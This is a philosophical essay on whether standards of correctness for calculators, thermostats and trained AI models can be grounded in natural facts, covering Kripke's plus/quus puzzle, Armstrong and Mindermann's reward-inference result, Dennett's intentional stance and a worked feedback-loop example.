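# Grounding standards of correctness for AI systems in natural facts

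## What a natural standard of correctness for a machine must do

A standard of correctness is whatever sorts a system's states or acts into correct and incorrect ones. People often apply such standards to machines, as when they say that a thermostat misread the temperature or that a language model got a date wrong. Philosophers disagree about what makes these verdicts true. On one view, the people who build and use a machine supply the standard, and without them nothing it did would be correct or incorrect. Naturalists look for the standard in facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks of the machine. They have proposed facts about feedback control, about how a system corrects its errors and keeps itself going, and about what natural selection, learning or training shaped it to do.

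It is hard to ground a standard of correctness for a machine in natural facts, as a simple example shows. Somebody keys 57 + 68 into a printing calculator, and it prints 5. Nearly everyone would call that an error, because the sum is 125. Yet the calculator broke no law of physics. Its printer may have jammed so that only the last digit reaches the paper, and then it did exactly what a device with a jammed printer does. Someone could even describe it as a machine for finding the last digit of a sum, which would make 5 the right answer. The fact that 57 and 68 make 125 doesn't settle whether this device is for giving sums.

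The same gap appears in a puzzle about people that the philosopher Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* distinguishes two senses in which "125" is the correct answer to "68 + 57". It is correct in an arithmetical sense because it is the sum, and correct in a meta-linguistic sense only if the person answering means addition by "+". Kripke's sceptic imagines a rule that agrees with addition for small numbers but gives 5 for larger ones, and asks what fact shows that the person was not following that rule all along. Feser's *Kripke contra computationalism* (2012) applies the puzzle to computers. Calling an output of 5 a malfunction presupposes that the machine was running a program for addition, which is what is in doubt.

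The everyday answer is that the manufacturer meant the calculator to add. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, uses intended functions of this kind to define malfunction. An artefact malfunctions when it fails to perform its intended function, provided that the function is physically possible and that a competent operator was trying to use the artefact for that purpose in the conditions its design allows for. By this definition the jammed printer has malfunctioned, but a car with an empty tank has not, and neither has a computer operated by a two-year-old. A slip of the user's finger is not a malfunction either. Baker insists that malfunctions are as real as telephones, although neither could exist in a world without minds.

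The designer's intentions may be enough to set the standard of correctness for a calculator. Trained AI systems are harder, because no engineer decided what each of their internal states is for, and a developer and a customer may want the same system to do different things. A theorist who wants to explain how meaning arises at all also cannot start from a manufacturer's intentions, because those intentions are already about something.

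### Norms that describe, and two kinds of failure

A heart is supposed to pump blood. This is a functional norm, which describes what hearts are for, whereas a prescriptive norm gives someone a reason to act. Teleosemantic theories rely on functional norms because they hold that the content of a representation depends on functions, usually the effects for which selection kept or copied a trait. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), defenders of these theories regard functional norms as descriptive, and may all agree that no claim about what anyone ought to do follows from a function without further premises. A gun that jams has failed by its functional norm, even if everyone present is glad that it jammed.

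Kripke's sceptic demands a fact that determines both which rule a person was following (the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the Constitution Demand) and how she ought to answer now (the Normativity Demand). Read strictly, the Normativity Demand requires a prescriptive norm. Paul Boghossian's formulation, which the encyclopedia counts among the clearest, requires only that if "green" means green, then it applies correctly to green things and incorrectly to the rest. A functional norm could in principle sort correct from incorrect uses in this way, and a theory can explain that sorting without showing that the norm gives anyone a reason to act.

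The standard must also distinguish malfunction from misrepresentation. A part or system malfunctions when it fails to do what it has the function of doing. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin malfunctions, but it doesn't misrepresent anything. Misrepresentation requires a state with content, one that presents the world as being one way when it is another. The two failures often occur together. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023), a paper on whether the states of language models mean anything by themselves, gives the example of neurons in the primary visual cortex that have the function of detecting edges. When these neurons fire and no edge is there, they both malfunction and misrepresent.

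Misrepresentation and malfunction can also occur separately. An animal's predator alarm may go off at every rustle in the grass and be wrong most of the time, yet still be working as selection shaped it to work, because a missed predator does far more harm than a false alarm. In the calculator, the printer could jam while the memory still holds 125, which would be a malfunction without misrepresentation. Anyone who reports "an error" in an AI system should say which of these failures they mean, because evidence for one is often no evidence for the other.

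### Five tests for a natural standard

Writers on this subject make at least five demands of a natural standard. Few make all five, and some of the demands are disputed.

An account must leave *room for error*, and it can easily fail to. Jerry Fodor showed how with a crude causal theory, on which a mental state represents whatever kind of thing always causes it. Suppose that a small fox produces in Joan the state that cats usually produce. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of the argument, the crude theory implies that her state represents "a cat or a small fox", so Joan has made no mistake. The calculator can't make a mistake either if its function is to do whatever it is disposed to do, because if it prints 5, then printing 5 is part of its function. Fred Dretske, one of the founders of teleosemantics, put great weight on leaving room for error. In a passage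 quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, he argued that only a system with "the capacity to get things wrong" has anything close to meaning when it gets things right.

A natural standard of correctness must allow for lasting failures as well as lapses. The damaged gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even though it cannot secrete any. Some philosophers of biology equate abnormal functioning with what is statistically unusual. Their view can count one bad calculator as malfunctioning, but it has difficulty when a whole production run prints 5, because the error is then no longer unusual.

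An account is *determinate* if it picks out one standard rather than several rivals. The demand for determinacy is Kripke's Constitution Demand applied to machines. Fodor raised a version of it against accounts that base content on function. If people can describe a function in several equally good ways, and the content of a state varies with the description they choose, then natural facts do not fix the content. Not everyone accepts the demand. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the traditional worries about determinacy are misguided once one treats theories of content as scientific explanations. Bergman, as discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compares the indeterminacy that remains for simple animals to ordinary vagueness. How much indeterminacy is tolerable probably depends on what the standard is for. It does little harm if the rival standards agree on every case that will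 ever come up, but if the 5 is correct under one of them, the account has not explained what an error is.

An account must start from a *clean base*, a set of facts that contains no meanings or intentions. Dretske had to revise his 1981 definition of information because it mentioned background knowledge. Knowledge is about something, so the definition assumed what he later wanted to explain. Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo go further with a condition they call "zero semantic commitment": a machine may have capacities of its own, but nobody may build meanings into it or load them from outside. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, replies that nothing can meet this condition, including Floridi and Taddeo's own proposal. They fault rival systems for having built-in goals, yet a system without goals cannot try or succeed at anything, so a standard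 of correctness would have nothing to apply to. Müller therefore separates goals from meanings. He holds that plants and protozoa have goals but no semantics. If he is right, a natural account may start from goals, as long as it can explain them without appeal to minds.

Language models learn from human writing, which already has meaning, so they fail Floridi and Taddeo's condition from the start. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply this condition only to basic representations, those whose content does not derive from other contentful states. More complex representations, including human words, may take their meaning from states that already have it. This rule seems more reasonable, since almost everything people know about distant places and times would fail the stricter one.

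A standard must also hold with *no interpreter*, meaning no person whose reading of the system determines what its states mean or what counts as its success. Stevan Harnad made this demand in 1990 because he worried that the symbols in a computer program have meaning only through the people who read them. He was elaborating John Searle's 1980 argument that running a program is not enough for understanding. The demand is close to the clean-base test, but an account can pass that test and still need an interpreter. According to *Interpretational Semantics*, a system adds if it is described by the plus function. This account passes the clean-base test, since the calculator's circuits contain only voltages. But describing the circuits in terms of addition requires pairing voltages with numbers, and if several pairings fit, someone has to choose one. Written specifications can need an interpreter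 too. *Computational Intention* points out that the definition of a greatest common divisor only states a relation between three numbers until someone takes it as saying what a program should do.

The remaining test is *ownership*, which requires that the standard belong to the system and not only to its users. In *Minds, Machines and Meaning*, Dretske (1986) denies that computers deal in numerical information at all, because symbols count as information only if they are relevant to the entity that manipulates them. When the calculator prints 5, the shopkeeper loses money, not the calculator. Müller makes the same complaint about Luc Steels's experiments with communicating robots. The experimenters measure communicative success, but Müller asks to whom it is a success, given that programmers chose the settings that produce it. Coelho Mollo and Millière require only that the system itself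 use the information its states carry. A system to which nothing matters seems unable to meet Dretske's requirement, but a calculator's memory might meet this weaker one, because what the printer prints depends on what the memory holds.

### What training does to a model

Applying these tests to AI takes a few terms from machine learning. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, called weights or parameters, and a large language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 has more than a hundred billion of them. The model takes in text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next in some stretch of text and computes a loss, a number that is larger the worse the prediction was. The usual choice is

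loss = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens).

Suppose the text contains "57 + 68 = 125", and treat "125" as one token. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.2, the loss is about 1.6 (using natural logarithms). If it gave a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.1. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over an enormous body of writing. Developers call this stage pre-training. The loss depends on what the text says, not on whether the arithmetic is correct, so if the text had contained the misprint "57 + 68 = 5", the same procedure would have pushed the model towards 5.

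Reinforcement learning trains a system using a reward, a number that is higher for better outputs, and makes outputs that received higher rewards more probable. A policy is the rule that maps a system's situation to its next act, or to a probability for each possible act. A language model's policy is the network with its current weights, which maps the text so far to the next token. The training program uses the reward to change the weights, and the model does not need to receive the reward as an input.

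Pre-training yields a model that continues text plausibly. Developers usually follow it with preference tuning, which raises the probability of outputs that human or automated raters prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known method, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. Developers use these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would judge a new answer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, without straying too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and adjusts the language model's weights directly from the compared pairs.

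Deployment begins when people put the model to use. The weights normally stay fixed from then on, and examples in a prompt can change how the model answers without changing the weights. A system's deployment function is what people design, deploy or use it to do. This may differ from what training selected for, and a lot of confusion about AI errors comes from treating one as evidence of the other.

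### Cause, target and interpreter

People are involved throughout this process, but a standard without a human interpreter is still possible. A person can be involved in three ways, and the phrase "without a human interpreter" rules out only one of them.

The engineers who write the training program and the people who wrote the training text help cause the standard, and they may have many intentions in doing so. But the way a state came to have its meaning doesn't settle whether it would have that meaning without someone reading it in. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium and learned of it entirely from others, yet their thoughts are about uranium. Similarly, a breeder's plans explain a greyhound's build, but the greyhound's heart would still have the function of pumping blood if the breeder forgot them.

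Raters in preference tuning may also be the people whom training selected the system to please. A naturalist could compare them to the bees that some orchids attract by looking like bees. Selection worked through what the bees perceived, but nobody thinks a bee's interpretation of the flower gives the flower its function. Raters might likewise be a part of the language model's environment whose responses decided what survived. But unlike bees, raters understand the answers they compare and often mean to teach the model something. For the analogy to hold, the naturalist has to show that the raters' approval matters as an event in the training history, so that the standard would stay the same if the raters later changed their minds about what they had been rewarding.

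A system's training history may not make clear which standard of correctness it supports. Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine judges who rank answers solely by how much truth they contain, and conclude that tuning on these rankings gives a model's states the function of tracking the world. But a judge who is fooled rewards a false answer, so the same tuning could also be described as selection for seeming true. This problem of determinacy would arise even if a standard could hold without anyone interpreting the system.

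A rough test of whether a machine's standard of correctness is natural is to check whether it depends on an interpreter. The test holds the machine's wiring, history and surroundings fixed, changes only what somebody takes the machine to be doing, and checks whether the verdicts on its outputs change. If 5 becomes correct because the shopkeeper now regards the calculator as a last-digit machine, the shopkeeper is the interpreter. On Baker's account the manufacturer is also an interpreter, because the manufacturer's intention gives the calculator the function of adding, in addition to causing it to exist. The same person can both shape a machine and interpret it. A developer might build a coding assistant, rate its answers during tuning, and later announce what counts as success for it. The building and rating are compatible with a natural standard, but if the verdicts depend on the announcement,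 the standard is the developer's.

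## Why a record of behaviour is not enough

Suppose somebody watches the jammed calculator for years, writes down every sum keyed in and every number it prints, and somehow adds what it would print for all the sums that nobody tries. They then have a complete record of the calculator's dispositions, meaning what it would do in given circumstances, errors included. This record does not contain the calculator's standard of correctness. Its entry for 57 + 68 is 5 and its entry for 20 + 30 is 0, but nothing in the record marks either entry as a mistake, so anyone who calls them mistakes is adding something to the record.

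### Plus and quus

The best-known argument that behaviour leaves the standard open comes from Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Imagine a woman who has never added a number as large as 57. Kripke defines a function called quus, for which he uses the symbol ⊕:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise.

Somebody now asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. The sceptic tells her she should have answered 5, because she has always used "+" to mean quus. Her past answers can't refute him, since plus and quus agree on every sum she has done. He grants that her memory is perfect and lets her cite any fact about her mind or behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), these concessions show that he isn't raising a doubt about what she can know. If she still can't find a fact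 that makes it true that she meant plus by "+", he concludes that there is none.

She might reply that she learned a method, not a list of answers. To add x and y, she counts out x marbles, counts out y more, pushes the heaps together and counts them all. The sceptic then asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which gives the same results as counting for small heaps but different results for large ones. Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, find the same regress when people try to govern AI systems by written rules. In an example they take from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a machine with the goal of making people smile paralyses their faces into a grin. A further rule against doing so could also be misinterpreted. So adding the written instructions to the record of behaviour only adds more text to interpret.

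Kripke raises two objections to the more promising-looking dispositional view, on which she means plus if she is disposed to answer with sums. First, her dispositions don't cover every number. Some numbers are so long that she would die before she finished reading them, so a version of quus that differs from plus only at those numbers fits every answer she would ever give. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19. If Smith means whatever function fits his answers, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct.

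According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kripke's main complaint is that dispositions concern only what a speaker will say, whereas what she means by "plus" determines what she should say. This is the Normativity Demand again. Its strict form requires a reason to act, and a functional norm doesn't have to meet that requirement. The objections about finite dispositions and mistakes are harder to avoid, because they arise even if we only want to sort answers into correct and incorrect.

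### When the machine breaks

Kripke argued in a 1984 lecture that machines face this problem too, because appealing to a machine's program does not settle which function it computes. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess 2016) explains the lecture, working from a transcript. The lecture attacked functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by the roles they play, much as carrying a one is the same step whether a gear or an electric pulse does it. Kripke argued that because a program is an abstract object and a computer is a physical one, a functionalist has to say what makes a particular computer an implementation of one program and not another.

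Any real machine has limited storage, so it can't multiply every pair of numbers. Burgess imagines a function called nultiplication, which gives the product for inputs below some enormous number N and zero for the rest. If N is larger than any number anyone will ever try to multiply, nobody will ever see a machine produce an output that fits one function but not the other.

Real machines also break. One response is that the machine would give the right product if it didn't malfunction. Kripke's answer, which Burgess regards as the crucial point of the lecture, is that malfunctioning is not a physical property of the machine. At most there is a physical fact about whether the machine is malfunctioning *considered as an implementation of* some program. The same machine can at the same moment be malfunctioning relative to one program and working perfectly relative to another, and the physical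 facts don't determine which program is the relevant one.

An eight-bit adder, for example, can hold whole numbers from 0 to 255. Given 200 + 100, it produces 44, because 300 doesn't fit and the circuit drops 256. That answer is wrong for someone counting stock but right for someone who wants arithmetic modulo 256, in which the numbers start again at 0 after 255. Some checksum programs rely on this. A complete table of the adder's inputs and outputs would be the same for both people.

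Buechner (2011), in *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules*, describes the difficulty as circular. To find out which function a machine computes, an observer has to idealise its behaviour by setting its breakdowns aside, but identifying the breakdowns requires already knowing the function. In practice people settle the question by asking what the designer intended, since, as Kripke noted, the machines we deal with have rarely just fallen from the sky. However, a record of the machine's behaviour doesn't include the designer's intention.

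Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends functionalism against this charge, arguing that the usual definition of computing, as applied to physical machines, needs only "a very minor and natural elaboration" to avoid circularity. One obvious candidate is a clause about working conditions, so that a machine computes addition if it would output sums as long as the voltage stayed within certain limits and certain parts kept their shape. An engineer could state these conditions without mentioning addition, so the definition wouldn't be circular.

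With a clause like this, there is an objective fact about what the machine would do under the listed conditions. But another list could include the jam in the printer, and under those conditions the calculator computes the last digit of the sum. The definition applies equally well to both lists. That may be enough for a functionalist who accepts that a machine can compute several functions at once, but it doesn't help the shopkeeper determine whether 5 was an error.

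### Idealised conditions

Philosophers have tried similar repairs for people. Simon Blackburn compares a person's disposition to add with the fragility of a glass. A glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there, and a person may likewise be disposed to add numbers she would not live long enough to read. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Boghossian replies that the glass on Alpha Centauri would still be an ordinary glass, while the person might need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this gives her the potential to be world champion.

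Blackburn's reply works better for machines than for people. Engineers can build an adder from nearly identical stages, one for each digit, each of which passes its carry to the next. They can attach another stage without altering the rest, and they know what the longer adder will do. So the limit on size is probably not the most serious problem for a calculator. But this answer relies on how the adder works inside, which a table of outputs doesn't include.

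Breakdowns are harder to deal with. Jared Warren suggests counting only answers given in normal situations, where nothing such as drink or exhaustion interferes with the person's thinking. The test is then whether the proportion of her answers that differ from the sum shrinks towards zero as she gives more of them. The encyclopedia objects that someone who passes this test might still mean a function like quus and be getting it wrong almost every time. To rule this out, Warren seems to need the further condition that she means plus. The same problem arises with the calculator. A physicist can describe the jam, but classifying it as interference and the gear that carries the one as a working part requires a decision about what the device is for.

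David Lewis held that some properties and functions are objectively more natural than others, and he hoped that this ranking, added to the facts about behaviour, would settle which function is the correct standard. On his view, adding is more natural than quadding because a quadder does one thing with small numbers and something else with large ones. Burgess says he can only meet the suggestion with an incredulous stare. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Even if there were one, it might count a broken machine as working correctly. A calculator jammed so that it shows only the last digit of each sum computes addition modulo 10 without exception, and mathematicians find that function perfectly natural.

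### Goals, planners and Occam's razor

Simplicity can be made precise, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) tests whether it is enough to identify an agent's preferences from its behaviour. The paper concerns inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Most methods assume that the agent is close to rational. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what can be inferred if nobody knows how rational the agent is.

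They describe an agent using three mathematical objects. The reward function R assigns a number between −1 and 1 to every act in every state. The policy π gives the act that the agent takes in each state. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the agent's skill and all of its biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy if

p(R) = π.

The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up knows the agent's policy π perfectly, so it knows what the agent would do in every state. This is again the complete record of dispositions. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with human preferences, but their mathematics applies to anything with a policy. The reward function R serves as the standard of correctness, since an act is a mistake if another act would have led to more reward.

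Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that ignores R and always returns π. Even complete knowledge of a policy therefore rules out no reward function. This matters if an AI system is supposed to serve the goals it infers. Drawing on a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, there is a reward function it can't rule out under which its shortfall from the best possible outcome is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

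A planner that ignores its input looks like a cheat, and one would expect Occam's razor to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. They then construct three degenerate pairs, all compatible with π:

| Pair | What the system wants | How it chooses | Its mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
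| (p_π, 0) | Nothing: every act has reward 0 | It follows π whatever the reward | None |
| (p_g, R_π) | To do what it does: reward 1 for the act in π, 0 for any other | It takes the act with the highest immediate reward | None |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | To avoid what it does: reward −1 for the act in π, 0 for any other | It takes the act with the lowest immediate reward | Every act |

These three pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. In any compatible pair, applying p to R yields π, so the pair can't be much simpler than π. A programmer who already has π needs only a little more code to write any of the three.

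Any pair can also be replaced by one with the opposite goal. Define the planner −p by the rule −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π, so the new pair produces the same behaviour. If a sensible pair describes a woman who wants money and is fairly good at getting it, another pair of about the same length describes her as wanting to get rid of money and being fairly bad at it.

The second theorem, which Armstrong and Mindermann state informally, combines these points. A "reasonable" pair is one that captures human judgements about a person's biases and rationality. For any such pair, there are simpler, degenerate pairs compatible with the same policy, and there is a pair of similar complexity with the opposite reward function. They prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the minimum complexity and that reversing the goal adds little complexity, provided that the programming language can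 express a few basic operations briefly. Without this condition, someone who already knew the reasonable pair could invent a language that expresses it in one character.

The claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is only a conjecture, based on the argument that people's biases take a lot of information to describe. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more so for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to get such amounts right. The conjecture is plausible for people but less so for a thermostat, whose intended goal might be as short to write down as the degenerate ones. Simplicity might then produce a tie, which wouldn't single out the intended pair either.

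### Ninety turns to the left

A record of behaviour isn't enough to tell how many errors a system has made. Suppose a system reaches the same fork 100 times and goes left 90 times. If left is the correct turn, it has erred 10 times, and if right is correct, it has erred 90 times. It may also have made no errors, if the correct behaviour is exactly this mix, as it could be for a patrol robot that has to vary its route so that burglars can't predict it.

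A common model of imperfect choice is

P(left) = 1/(1 + exp(−bD)).

D is the reward for going left minus the reward for going right. The number b measures how closely the system's choices follow its rewards. With a large positive b it nearly always takes the better turn, with b = 0 it goes either way at random, and with a negative b it tends to take the worse turn. Setting P(left) to 0.9 gives exp(−bD) = 1/9, so

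bD = ln 9 = 2.197.

The data determine only the product bD. A system with b = 1 and D = 2.197 wants left and is fairly good at choosing it, while a system with b = −1 and D = −2.197 wants right and usually fails to choose it, yet both fit the data perfectly. More observations make the estimate of bD more precise (the standard error is about 0.33 after 100 turns and 0.03 after 10,000), but they don't determine b and D separately. The model doesn't cover the patrol robot, whose reward depends on the proportion of turns over the whole run and not on any single turn.

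An experimenter might try to separate the two by adding a bonus worth one unit of reward to the right. If b = 1, left choices should fall to 77 per cent. If b = −1, they should rise to 96 per cent. But if they fall to 77 per cent, someone who favours b = −1 can reply that the system dislikes the bonus, so its value to the system is −1. Then D goes from −2.197 to −1.197, bD is 1.197, and the model again predicts 77 per cent. The experiment can therefore separate the two only if the experimenter already knows whether the bonus is good for the system.

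### Assuming that the system is rational

Designers of inverse reinforcement learning programs usually assume that b is positive. Maximum-entropy methods, for instance, assume that an agent chooses acts with probability proportional to the exponential of their value. With b set to 1, the program infers that D is 2.197 and that the system wants left. This assumption about the planner goes beyond the recorded behaviour, though it is often reasonable. It fails when an agent makes the same mistake repeatedly, because the program then treats the mistake as a preference. For example, it would infer that a beginner who loses every game of chess wants to lose.

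Some researchers have built particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, into their models and inferred preferences and biases together. Armstrong and Mindermann call a different method promising. The program starts by assuming that the agent is roughly rational, then adjusts its model of the agent's planning to fit the agent's systematic mistakes. They point out that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these "normative assumptions" and compare their result to Hume's claim that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is".

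The comparison is loose. The claim that a system wants to go left is descriptive, and it doesn't imply that anyone ought to help it do so. The theorem rules out inferring one kind of fact, the system's goal, from another, its policy. Some natural fact outside the policy could still settle which goal the system has.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett would question whether any such further fact is needed. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), he describes predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. In his view, if this strategy reliably predicts what the system does, the system really has those beliefs and desires. "Real Patterns" (1991) adds that the patterns an interpreter picks out this way are objective. A pattern is present in some data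 if the data can be described more briefly than by listing them item by item, even if the description has to allow for noise.

The turns at the fork contain a real pattern by this measure. Listing 100 turns takes 100 bits, one for each, while an efficient code that uses the 90 per cent preference for left needs about 47 bits on average. But all three readings of the system can predict left with probability 0.9 at every turn, so they compress the record equally well, and labelling the ten turns to the right as errors saves no bits.

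Dennett's assumption of rationality excludes the reading on which the system is trying to turn right and errs 90 times. That seems fair, because it is hard to see why something that almost always acted against its supposed goal should count as having that goal. But the assumption leaves open whether the system made ten errors or none. Dennett accepts that two interpreters may find different patterns in the same behaviour, each dismissing as noise what the other explains, and that there may be no deeper fact that makes one of them right. This matters little if the aim is prediction. But anyone who has to say whether the ten right turns were errors can do so only by choosing an interpretation, even if each pattern exists whether or not anybody notices it.

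### Facts beyond behaviour

We could look for a further fact in the mechanism that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, and he can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. These goals are opposites in this hand, yet calling fits both. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm might see whether her estimate depended on the cards or on Bob's manner. They add that this works only if the parts of the algorithm that seem to represent the cards and Bob really do, so the observer also needs an account of what makes a state represent anything.

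Some philosophers doubt that a system's physical mechanism determines even which program it runs. Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. David Chalmers's *Does a rock implement every finite-state automaton?* rejects this argument and offers an account on which a system must meet very strong constraints to implement a given automaton. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, accepts that implementation depends purely on an observer's ascription. If Chalmers is right, looking inside a machine can rule out many rival programs, but it might not rule out rival standards of correctness, since the eight-bit adder has the same circuit whether or not 44 is the right answer. A feedback loop is a more promising kind of mechanism because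 it physically compares a measured value with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference.

Self-maintenance could provide a basis for distinguishing correct turns from errors, which the record of turns at the fork does not. If the system recharges its battery on the left and runs down on the right, going left helps keep it in existence, however anyone interprets its behaviour. Its training history could also provide a basis. Suppose two systems each go left 90 times in 100, but training rewarded one for every left turn and the other for keeping to a mix of 90 left turns and 10 right turns. If history sets the standard, the first has made ten errors and the second has made none.

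The remaining candidate is use, meaning what people or other parts of a system do with an output. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) describe Lucie, whose bank rejects her mortgage application because an AI system called SmartCredit gave her a score of 550. She asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her the network and explains that programmers trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. She already knows how the bank uses the score. She could accept all this and still wonder whether 550 is a claim about her credit or a prediction of what an assessor would have written. If assessors tended to misjudge people like her, 550 could correctly predict an assessor's score and still be wrong about her credit.

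## Finding a standard in a feedback loop

A thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a set value, and runs the heater harder the further the temperature falls short. Engineers call the gap between the measured and set values the error. This is negative feedback, in which the error drives action that shrinks it. If a machine physically computes its own error, perhaps nobody has to stipulate what counts as an error.

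### Purpose as control by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) argued that some machines have purposes in this sense. Their essay helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. According to *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener came to the idea through an unsuccessful wartime project, in which the error was the distance between a target and the exploding shells.

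"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change in a thing relative to its surroundings. Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". The goal is a final condition in which the thing reaches a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. Purposeful behaviour is also teleological if the remaining difference between the thing's state and the goal controls the behaviour along the way. A torpedo homing in on a ship behaves teleologically because it keeps correcting its course. A snake's strike at a frog is purposeful but not teleological, because it is too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it once it has begun.

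Rosenblueth and colleagues deny that every machine has a purpose. People design clocks for a purpose, but a clock's hands don't move towards any final condition. A gun can be used for a purpose, but it can also be fired at random. The designer's intentions therefore don't settle whether the machine itself has a purpose, since a clockmaker's intentions are as clear as those of someone building a homing torpedo. On this account, a machine with a purpose can still fail. If a homing machine overshoots each time it corrects its course, its swings can grow until it misses its target. They compare it to a patient with a diseased cerebellum, whose hand swings more and more widely while lifting a glass of water to the mouth, until the water spills.

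But the words "may be interpreted" seem to put an interpreter into the definition of purpose. The essay concedes that the phrase might look too vague to be useful, but defends the concept of purpose with the example of voluntary action. It argues that someone who decides to drink chooses the purpose, not the muscle contractions, and that her purpose is a physiological fact. This may be true of her, but it doesn't help with a torpedo, which makes no voluntary choices. The essay later defines error as the gap between the present state and the "final state interpreted as the purpose", so even the stricter notion of control by feedback depends on the word "interpreted".

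If somebody's interpretation gives the torpedo its goal, the account fails the no-interpreter test. The phrase could instead work like "visible", which applies to things people can see even when nobody is looking. Mentioning an interpreter would then only be a way of referring to some feature of the behaviour, and a theorist would have to say which feature. Negative feedback suggests that the goal is the value of the measured quantity at which the corrective action would stop. An engineer could find this value without knowing what anybody wants from the machine.

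### A heater with a faulty sensor

Suppose a heater has a reference value of 20 degrees. For each degree by which the sensor's reading falls short of 20, the heater supplies enough heat to keep the room 9 degrees warmer than it would otherwise be. The loop gain, which measures how strongly the loop reacts to an error, is therefore 9. Write T for the temperature of the room, O for the temperature outside and s for the sensor's reading. The room settles where

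T = O + 9(20 − s).

If the sensor is accurate, then s = T. Putting T for s gives 10T = O + 180, so

T = (O + 180)/10.

When it is 5 degrees outside, the room settles at 185/10 = 18.5. If the outside temperature falls to 0, it settles at 180/10 = 18.0. The room cools by half a degree, whereas an unheated room would have cooled by the full 5. Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, derives the general rule that a loop divides the effect of a disturbance by one plus the size of its gain. He wanted to rebuild psychology on control theory, and he had people use a control stick to hold a bar of light steady on a screen while a computer disturbed it. He estimated their gain at 30 or more, so the bar moved at most about 3 per cent as far as it would have if no one had corrected it.

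The heater never warms the room to 20 degrees in cold weather. At 18.5 the error is 1.5, and this error produces the 13.5 degrees of warming that keep the room at 18.5. If the error shrank to zero, the heater would go off and the room would cool. So an error in the engineer's sense is not by itself a mistake, because a heater in perfect working order has a nonzero error all winter.

Now let the sensor read 2 degrees too high, so that s = T + 2, with 5 degrees outside again. Then

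T = 5 + 9(20 − T − 2) = 167 − 9T,

which gives T = 16.7 and s = 18.7. The fault has raised the reading by only 0.2 of a degree and lowered the room by 1.8. The loop has countered the sensor's fault in the same way that it counters the weather, by cancelling nine-tenths of its effect on the reading. The controlled variable, the quantity the loop actually holds steady against disturbance, is the reading. The people in the room care about the room, but no part of the loop singles it out.

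A heater with an accurate sensor and a reference value of 18 would also settle at (5 + 162)/10 = 16.7. The two heaters would produce the same room temperature in any weather, so we can't use a record of that temperature to distinguish a faulty heater set to 20 from a working one set to 18. Looking inside the heater is of limited help, because the comparator, the part that takes the difference, compares two voltages, and anyone who says the sensor reads high must already have decided which voltage stands for which temperature. A repairer could fix the fault by replacing the sensor or by repainting the dial.

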